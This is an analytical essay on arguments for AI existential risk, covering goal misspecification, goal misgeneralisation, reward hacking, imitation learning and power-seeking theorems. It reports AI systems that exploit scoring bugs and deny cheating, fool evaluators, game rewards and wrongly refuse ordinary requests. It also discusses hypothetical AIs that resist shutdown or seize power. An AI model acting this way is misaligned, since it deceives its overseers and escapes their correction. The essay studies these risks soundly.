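A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, and the models do less well where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

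The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, drawing partly on OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and the gap was growing. This is a serious objection to forecasts of superintelligence in 2027, but it matters much less to a premise with a deadline of 2070. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if horizons in real work doubled only once a year, they would reach the extrapolated lengths about five years late.

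AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

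The second premise looks even stronger. Carlsmith's main doubt was that useful work might not require agents that plan and understand their situation, because collections of narrow tools might do it just as well. Since then, companies have put much effort into building agents. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though people still set its research priorities. Revenue is also growing faster each year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an annualized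 rate of about eightfold so far in 2026.

A reader might therefore treat both premises as nearly certain. That would roughly double Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, to about 10 per cent, but raise the superforecasters' estimate only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the disagreement is about the later premises. Present trends are relevant to those too, because Carlsmith saw the automation of AI research as one of the main ways society could run out of time to correct its mistakes.

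### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is transformative but doubt that it would lead to anything like what the fifth premise describes. By "normal" they mean that we should not think of AI as a separate species, or as a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. They do not mean that it is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

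An important part of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* is the distinction between capability, or how well a system performs tasks, and power, or how much it can change the world. According to an online summary, the paper argues that people owe their power to their tools, not to raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" stops making sense as a single idea once we separate capability from power. A brilliant system that can't open a bank account or enter a factory has very little power. People can limit an AI's power by auditing and monitoring it, giving it only the access its job requires, and installing the equivalent of circuit breakers.

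Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the latest statement of the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), with more emphasis on how much institutions will have to change. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. A new drug, for instance, still needs clinical trials however quickly an AI discovers it. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics mistakenly assume superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. They want alignment to be only one of many defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

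*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI could be completely different in kind from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. Misaligned AI raises a further problem, because many of the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow down people who follow rules. A hospital has to wait for a clinical trial, but an AI trying to gain power would not wait for anyone's approval. It would still need time to get hardware, electricity and people or robots to do physical work. These physical constraints are the more useful part of the argument against the fifth premise, and that argument is strongest if people limit what AIs can reach. The second premise is a reason to worry that they won't. A company that gives its agents access to its accounts and factories may well outcompete one that does not, in which case the AI would gain power because people kept giving it more access.

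Narayanan makes one large exception. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not "particularly losing sleep over it", partly because he and his colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve, and their position will be harder to defend if reviewers start accepting the papers.

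## How an AI could end up with the wrong goals, and how wrong they must be

Carlsmith's third premise, that safe agents would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, rests largely on how developers make AI. They choose a way of scoring a neural network's behaviour, and a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the network's numbers until its scores go up, so developers don't write its goals in directly. If the score rewards something other than what the developers wanted, the AI has a misspecified goal. Even if the score is right, the network may learn a goal that only happened to earn high scores in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Both have happened in small experiments and in commercial models. Most of the known errors are trivial, though, and an AI would need much worse goals before it would disempower humanity.

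### Misspecified goals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known illustration in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Thorstad quotes. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the entire biomedical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. The system has followed its instructions, but the people who gave them left out that they didn't want to be given cancer, because they would never have had to say so to another person.

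When resources are limited, a machine that maximizes only some of the things people value can, in plausible settings, produce outcomes that are arbitrarily bad for people who also value the rest. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites this theoretical result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. For example, a machine that maximizes only cures has a reason to take every hospital bed and every healthy body that now serves some other purpose.

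Real cases have been much milder. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe one in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). In 2017 researchers tried to teach an AI to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They rewarded the AI for the height of the red brick's underside, since a stacked brick sits higher off the ground. The AI learned to flip the red brick over, which raised its underside without any stacking.

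Human judges can replace the formula, but an AI can learn to exploit them too. Another early agent, meant to grasp a ball, learned to fool the people assessing it by hovering its arm between the ball and the camera. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

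OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unintended habit in commercial models to the rewards used in training. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had been training its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request. In 76 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward for this personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers given without that personality, partly because OpenAI reused some of the models' outputs as training data. By the time the company found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which developed the same habit.

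### Goal misgeneralisation

An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a maze game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. The researchers then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

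The agent still opened chests, so Thorstad slightly overstates the result when he writes that it began ignoring them. It had learned to value keys for their own sake, as well as the chests they opened. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it gave the agent more frequent signs of success. They compare this with human evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

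Developers may find this kind of error harder to catch. The Lego agent visibly failed to stack bricks from the start, so anyone watching could see that the reward was wrong. The key collector behaved well while keys were scarce. Its fault appeared only when its circumstances changed, which for a commercial system could be after release.

More varied training often helps. In another of the team's games, the agent had to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in a maze where the cheese originally lay in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers scattered the cheese over quite a large area in training. Developers also have to know which coincidences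 in the training data to remove. According to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages affects an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

Language models make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that models learned to choose answers by position when they were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. This happened even though the reward was accurate for every question. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this, though unevenly.

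Commercial models learn unintended lessons too. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for them and tried it on seven models, including versions of Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Something about the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained the words "invoice" and "voucher". Because the tool searches for failures, its results don't measure how often users encounter them. But many of the failures persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, and in a model with public training data, the team could often trace them to particular patterns in that data.

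### How wrong the goals have to be

Thorstad accepts that some misspecification and misgeneralisation will escape detection, but he doubts that the errors will be large enough for the obstacle argument to work. An AI that loves goblins or cares slightly too much about green tea, for example, would not overthrow anyone. He suggests two ways in which an AI could be misaligned badly enough to matter. In *catastrophic underweighting*, it treats disempowering humans as far less bad than it is. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that the amount it could achieve outweighs the harm of disempowering humans.

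To see how large these errors are, suppose an AI values green tea and could seize power from humans. Doing so would let it arrange 1,000 extra units of tea drinking, each a million cups. Its developers wanted it to value each unit at 1 point and human disempowerment at minus 1,000,000 points. The AI prefers to seize power if it gains more points than it loses.

| The AI's values | Gain from extra tea | Loss from disempowering humans | Net result of seizing power |
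|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 1,000,000 | −999,000 |
| Tea overvalued by 10 per cent | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 | 1,000,000 | −998,900 |
| Catastrophic underweighting | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 500 | +500 |
| Rapid swamping | 1,000 × 2,000 = 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | +1,000,000 |

With these invented numbers, the AI's values have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand before it prefers to seize power. An AI that gives too little weight to human disempowerment would give up human freedom for a modest amount of almost anything it valued. An AI that valued tea far above everything else would do so only for tea, so it could pass every test in which its developers tempted it with something else.

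The gain also depends on what the AI can do. Suppose it became powerful enough to settle other planets and fill them with tea drinkers, and so could arrange 2,000,000 extra units of tea. At the intended value of 1 point per unit, the tea would be worth twice as much as the loss, and the AI would prefer to seize power even though its values were exactly what the developers had asked for. Values that are harmless in a weak system can therefore be dangerous in a superintelligence. To stay safe as it became more capable, the AI would need to care less and less about each extra unit, or refuse to disempower people however much tea it would gain.

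This makes Thorstad's demand for evidence easier to meet for goals that can absorb unlimited resources, and harder to meet for goals that a modest amount would satisfy. He writes that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to the degree required, and the keys and coin examples support his claim. But an agent in a maze has no humans to disempower, so its mistakes show how an AI can acquire an unintended goal but not how strongly a more capable AI would hold it.

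### Understanding a value and acting on it

Russell's cancer machine seems less plausible now than it did in 2019, because today's language models understand that someone who asks for a cure doesn't want a tumour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini build on this in their argument about *language agents*, which are programs that give a language model a memory and ways to act, and store its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking its neighbours for votes.

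A person can tell an agent like this to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and the language model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it over. If the person tells it to open chests and explains that keys are useful for this, it will collect only as many keys as it needs. People can also read its plans and stop the dangerous ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini revise Carlsmith's figures in two illustrative ways, which lower the estimated risk, once people have built powerful agents, from about 10 per cent to 1.9 or 0.05 per cent.

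Thorstad tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it said no, because its goal would be to save lives and prevent suffering. It also rejected playing a game by collecting keys without opening chests, saying that the game gave no points for keys.

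The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from being motivated by it. A fraudster, for example, may understand honesty better than most honest people do. The AI researchers Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that systems trained by reinforcement could work out what we want, but "that is not the criterion by which they pick actions", because training selects whatever earns reward. Writing a goal in English does not remove the problem, because the trained model still determines how the goal is acted on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the model inside a language agent would not know that its words controlled an agent, and so would have no reason to slant them. That described many systems reasonably well in 2023, but companies now train the models themselves to work as agents.

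Some models have already acted in ways they evidently understood their users didn't want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores instead of solving the problem. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Cheating on a test is far less serious than taking over the world, but these cases show that a model's correct answer about what people want is weak evidence about what the model will do.

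Thorstad's questions to GPT-4o have the same weakness, because he asked about an outrageous plan in a conversation where nothing depended on the answer. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses a better test. Researchers ask the model, as an observer, what the right action would be in a situation. They then put the model into a matching situation as the agent and measure how far its action departs from its judgement. A review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), finds that this gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents, particularly under conflicting goals or social pressure.

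A gap between the values a model endorses and the values its decisions express does not prove that it has alien goals, because people have the same gap. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten language models with 47 human participants and found only a limited match between the two in both groups. It would be more telling to test whether a model acts on a value when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. If it stayed honest when lying earned more reward and it had no sign that anyone was checking, that would suggest honesty was guiding its choices. If it was honest only when honesty was rewarded, it would seem able to recognize honesty but be guided by something else.

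Good behaviour in training can't show that an AI has the right goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of learning to be honest, even if every verdict during training is correct. The two goals lead to identical behaviour until the evaluator makes a mistake. Researchers therefore have to test models in situations where the two goals would lead to different behaviour, or look inside the network to see what drives its decisions. *Principled Under Pressure* cites work by Reblitz-Richardson (2026) that takes the second approach. The models studied developed a broad grasp of morality while learning to predict text, but they used only a narrow part of it, concerned with harm, when deciding whether to refuse a request.

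Even a belief that a model defends well may have little effect on how training changes its behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) starts from the finding that models become more misaligned in other ways when they learn to exploit flaws in their rewards. Researchers tried to prevent this by first training a model on invented documents that taught it that exploiting rewards was compatible with being a good AI. The model maintained this belief in debates and under hostile questioning, but the misalignment still spread. Training prompts that presented the exploits as acceptable worked much better.

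The argument from moral understanding weakens Russell's example. A future AI is unlikely to give everyone cancer because it took an instruction too literally, and developers may find it easier to make an AI act on a concept it already has than to teach it the concept from scratch. But an AI could know exactly what people meant and still have a different goal, and its understanding would help it look trustworthy.

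### Systems that only imitate people

If reward causes the problem, developers might be safer training AI without it. Language models first learn to imitate people by predicting what they write. Cohen and Hutter, in a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, argue that a very advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. An advanced imitator should be good at imitating humans, so it should not do both, because that would make it an extremely poor imitation.

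Most of their paper answers arguments that an imitator would turn dangerous anyway. One argument is that the system might notice that people pursue goals, then pursue the same goals in the best possible way, which could include taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system intelligent enough to do that could surely tell human planning from perfect planning, and that its training would penalize it for confusing them. Another argument is that an imitator might predict that it is a character in a story about an AI that conquers the world. They reply that it would then write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to conquer the world.

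A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people may have failed to seize total control only because they couldn't, so we can't tell from history what they would do with the chance. The objection is somewhat persuasive about the risk of disempowerment, since a faithful copy of an ambitious person might well want to rule. It is less persuasive about the risk of extinction, because even most tyrants want people to rule over. The commenter still expected AIs that imitate people to be safe, mainly because they would not be very powerful.

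Imitation also limits the commercial value of these systems because, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out, there is no reason to expect pure imitation to produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. Developers who want more have to add something, and they have mostly added reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter don't extend their reassurance about imitators to the resulting systems. They contrast imitators with long-term planners "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and think regulators will need to restrict the spread of the planners.

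Today's leading models have had both kinds of training. Developers commonly penalize a model during reinforcement learning for straying too far from the original imitator, hoping it will stay roughly human. Cohen and colleagues tested this safeguard with an agent that played a teacher, while the language model Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, with a fixed limit on how far it could depart from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the limit was loose, the teacher learned to say nothing, so that the student would say nothing back and the teacher would keep earning half the maximum.

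A tighter limit on how far the agent could depart from Mixtral made the teacher fall silent less often, but it still happened. Under that limit, the agent's behaviour could be roughly 22,000 times likelier than it would be from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent had therefore moved a long way from the people Mixtral learned to imitate, even though it stayed fairly close to Mixtral.

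Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do in a situation it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take, especially simple ones. Reinforcement then steers it toward whichever of these earns the most reward. More human data helps only very slowly, because simple new situations keep arising. The proof applies to an idealized predictor that nobody could build. The silent teacher is not a catastrophic failure, and Cohen and colleagues say present systems are too weak to show the full failure they predict.

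Cohen and Hutter's argument is only partly reassuring about current models, and becomes less so as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which would ask a human for help whenever it was unsure what a person would do. In theory, keeping a model close to this imitator would prevent it from trying anything the human demonstrators would never attempt. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the approach might sacrifice some of the superhuman ability that developers wanted from reinforcement learning.

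## Whether an AI would seek power whatever its goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that survival, resources and other forms of power help with nearly every goal. If this is true, we might expect trouble from a capable AI without knowing which wrong goal it has learned. The goal could even be one that sounds harmless, such as caring slightly too much about green tea.

Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because these would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Omohundro had already listed similar "drives": to improve oneself, act rationally, protect oneself, preserve one's goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and avoid "counterfeit utility", which means registering success without achieving anything.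 He defined these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

### One goal followed through the list

Suppose a machine's only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It has a reason to survive, though it doesn't value survival in itself, because it will make more paperclips next year if it is still running. It would lose that reason if it were sure that a successor would make even more.

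The machine also has a reason to preserve its goal. If somebody changed that goal to having as few paperclips as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, and the machine would judge the change by its current goal. Bostrom thinks that goal preservation is in a sense more basic than survival, especially for software, which can copy itself or move to other hardware. Paperclips will keep being made as long as some capable machine has the goal of making them. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goals others could inspect. It might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they would trust it enough to make deals.

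A machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have a reason to acquire steel, energy and factories, because they would let it make more. It would also have a reason to improve itself, because a more intelligent machine could design better factories. Both reasons would remain however many paperclips it had made, since it would always value one more.

The list is shorter for a smaller goal. Russell's well-known example is a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do "if you're dead". The robot therefore has reason to avoid being destroyed or reprogrammed to fetch tea. But it needs only enough money for a coffee, and a second data centre wouldn't help. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance its own mind or hoard resources would delay the milk.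 So nearly any goal that takes time gives an AI some reason to keep running, but its reason to gather resources depends on how much they would help it achieve the goal.

Philosophers have also questioned the reasoning behind the list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that ranks its actions by the number of paperclips it expects would still give a low rank to letting someone change its goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Bostrom writes of raising the chances that a goal is realized, which suits fetching a coffee better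 than making as many paperclips as possible, a goal that is never complete.

### Whether the argument needs an evolved drive

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they suggest that people make this mistake because we are primates, and intelligence helped our ancestors gain social dominance. They argue that intelligence by itself no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems never went through natural selection. LeCun and Zador think we might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance if we had evolved from orangutans, which live mostly alone, or from Asian elephants, whose females live in close cooperative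 groups without clear hierarchies.

The lack of an instinct for dominance is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to enjoy ruling over us. But an AI built to make paperclips needs no instinct to resist being switched off. It only has to work out that it will make fewer paperclips if it is off. LeCun and Zador describe intelligence as the ability to use knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and that ability is enough for the machine to reach this conclusion. They also write that male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females, so even in their own example, dominance is a way to get something else.

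An AI without a survival instinct would value survival only as much as its goals required. Many people want to go on living even when they have no projects left, but a robot that only delivers coffee would have no reason to keep running after its last delivery. LeCun and Zador also write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", but that is reassuring only if developers can reliably set those goals.

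### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis and adds a third, which he thinks the obstacle argument needs:

1. Power would help agents to reach a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

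Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in other ways, such as working for a salary. So someone can find money useful, and even pursue it, without being willing to get it by any means. Fewer people would seek total and permanent control over humanity than would rob a bank. Thorstad thinks most people would find such control unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

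Whether an AI would pursue power depends on the drawbacks of pursuing it as well as on how useful power is. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him with his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might well fail. Others have replied that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks in seeking power. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the AI's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as harm to other people, which count only if the AI minds them. His answer is less convincing about time and the risk of failure, since a more capable agent would generally work faster and fail less often whatever it wanted.

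Even if AIs will pursue power, whether they will disempower humanity depends on how much they would mind doing so. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

Thorstad and the nation-state both hold back partly because they care about others, a motive an indifferent AI would lack. States also hold back because wars are expensive and their enemies resist, which might not deter an AI that was sure to win. These comparisons therefore give us little reason to expect restraint from an indifferent AI. But they do show that we can't infer that an AI would be indifferent just because power is useful. Evidence of indifference has to come from how AIs acquire their goals.

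### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals would lead an agent to seek power. The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It applies to an agent in a simplified world with a limited number of states, such as the positions in a maze. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent always takes the actions that earn it the most reward.

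A small example shows how the theorem works. A robot can either switch itself off permanently or go through a door into a hall. From the hall it can go to the kitchen, the workshop or the garden, where it then stays forever. The robot's goal is to maximize its average reward over an unlimited time, so only its final state matters. We can rank the four possible final states from best to worst in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

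| Best ending | Number of rankings | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Press the switch |
| Kitchen | 6 | Stay on |
| Workshop | 6 | Stay on |
| Garden | 6 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 rankings, or 75 per cent, because the door leads to three endings and pressing the switch leads to only one. This result doesn't depend on the robot fearing being off, since "off" is counted in exactly the same way as "garden". If the door led to 99 endings, staying on would be best in 99 per cent of the rankings.

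The theorem is about "most reward functions". There are infinitely many reward functions and nobody can count them all, so Turner and colleagues start with one function and shuffle its numbers. Suppose being off earns 10, the kitchen 6, the workshop 3 and the garden 0. This robot should switch itself off. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four endings, and in 18 of them the robot should go through the door.

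They prove that, under certain conditions, the same holds whatever reward function we start with. At least as many of its shuffled versions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the action that keeps fewer. So "most" can mean half or more of the shuffled versions, ignoring ties. It doesn't mean most of the reward functions that engineers write, or most of the goals that AIs learn.

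Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off gets 1/2 on average. A robot in the hall can choose the best of three endings, so it gets 3/4 on average. The robot has more power in the hall than when it is off, so staying on is, in this sense, a way of seeking power.

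Turner and colleagues also apply their result to the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the scoring system with another reward function, it will usually still be best not to die straight away, because a living player can reach thousands of endings. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who suggested that worries about power-seeking come from treating AIs like people. In their theorem, the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment.

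Keeping options open can be harmless. The theory also suggests that a robot moving through a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage. Reaching a more powerful position isn't always worthwhile, either. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues built, a move that leads to greater power has only a one in three chance of being best when they draw the rewards at random.

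Turner and colleagues also note that real agents usually can't see everything that matters to their task, and that trained AIs rarely act optimally. The results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AIs will seek power. The idea that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended the theory to many agents that don't act optimally. The extended theory only requires an agent to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its behaviour towards different outcomes.

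### What the count leaves out

One of Thorstad's three objections to using the theorem in the obstacle argument is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that already wanted to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to. An agent that seeks power in Turner's sense is only trying to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be drinking green tea, saving the whales or benefiting humanity. Disempowering people might even reduce the AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with, a point Thorstad takes from Gallow. This objection would be weaker if people kept trying to switch the AI off, because then it might have to disempower them to stay on.

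Thorstad also points out that a simple change to the environment can reverse the result. Suppose engineers replace the robot's single off state with a place he calls Dreamland, which the robot can never leave and where it can end up in any of nine harmless states, such as nine ways of counting sheep. Nine of the twelve possible endings are now in Dreamland, so 75 per cent of the rankings favour going there. If counting endings predicts what AIs will do, developers can solve the shutdown problem by building a big enough Dreamland. But a sophisticated robot would more likely see that the ways of counting sheep are much the same, and treat Dreamland like being off. In that case, counting endings is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

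This objection seriously weakens the percentages, because they depend on how somebody chose to divide the world into states. If we had described the kitchen, workshop and garden as a single ending called "on", the robot's choice would have come out even. We can still conclude, more modestly, that an agent that cares about something it can affect only while it is running has a reason to keep running, however we count the endings.

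Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's values shows little about what the agent will do. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four outcomes, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. But his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values much more likely than others, so the count doesn't mean that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that he would be more dangerous if we added more crimes to the list.

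Developers don't choose an AI's values at random, and Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But training can fail in ways that a child's normal upbringing doesn't. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an attempt by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) to work out which goals training is likely to produce. They considered only goals that fit an AI's training, and argued that an AI which learned one of these would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical rather than experimental, and it assumes that the AI does learn such a goal.

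Turner later became sceptical of conclusions like these. As Clark notes, Turner has argued that trained AIs do not optimize reward. A network shaped by reward need not try to get reward after training, so a theorem about agents that maximize reward may not apply to such a network.

Turner has also illustrated why counting can mislead, using a neural network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are vastly more ways to get those 992 sums right and most others wrong than to get nearly all sums right. Judging by counting alone, we would expect the network to fail on most new problems, yet such networks do learn to add. The example shows that we can't predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities, though it doesn't show that trained AIs will be safe.

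### Desires drawn at random

Gallow's argument is about what an agent wants, so it doesn't depend on how reward works in training. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He concedes two points to Bostrom by granting that Sia has desires and setting aside the possibility that training Sia for a task would make it want to do that task. He then asks whether Sia is more likely to make some choices than others.

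He finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. By a bias he means only that Sia is more likely to choose an option than it would be if it picked at random. With four options, a 26 per cent chance of choosing one of them would count. These biases are never guarantees, because for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires would favour each one.

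Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. Staying alive often gives an agent more choices later, but he argues that preferring to have more choices later isn't the same as preferring to survive, although the two may coincide in a particular decision. More options can also be a disadvantage, because choosing among them takes effort and other agents may resent whoever has them. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

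This is a good reply to the claim that almost every possible mind would grab resources, but Sia's desires are stranger than those of any AI we are likely to build. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one possible world from how much it likes another. Sia might love a world with a million paperclips, hate a world with a million and one, and love a world with a million and two. Most goals that people can describe are more orderly. An AI that always prefers more paperclips will have uses for steel that Sia may not have. An AI that has learned from human writing should also have more orderly desires, and they may include concern for people. Dropping Gallow's assumption could therefore make the danger greater or smaller, depending on what the AI wants.

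### When power is easy to compare

Tarsney agrees with Gallow and Thorstad that existing arguments are inadequate, but he thinks the thesis contains an important truth. He considers an agent that scores each outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected score. He assumes that, as far as we know, any outcome is as likely as any other to get a particular score, and that the agent doesn't give them all the same score. He considers an agent more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes.

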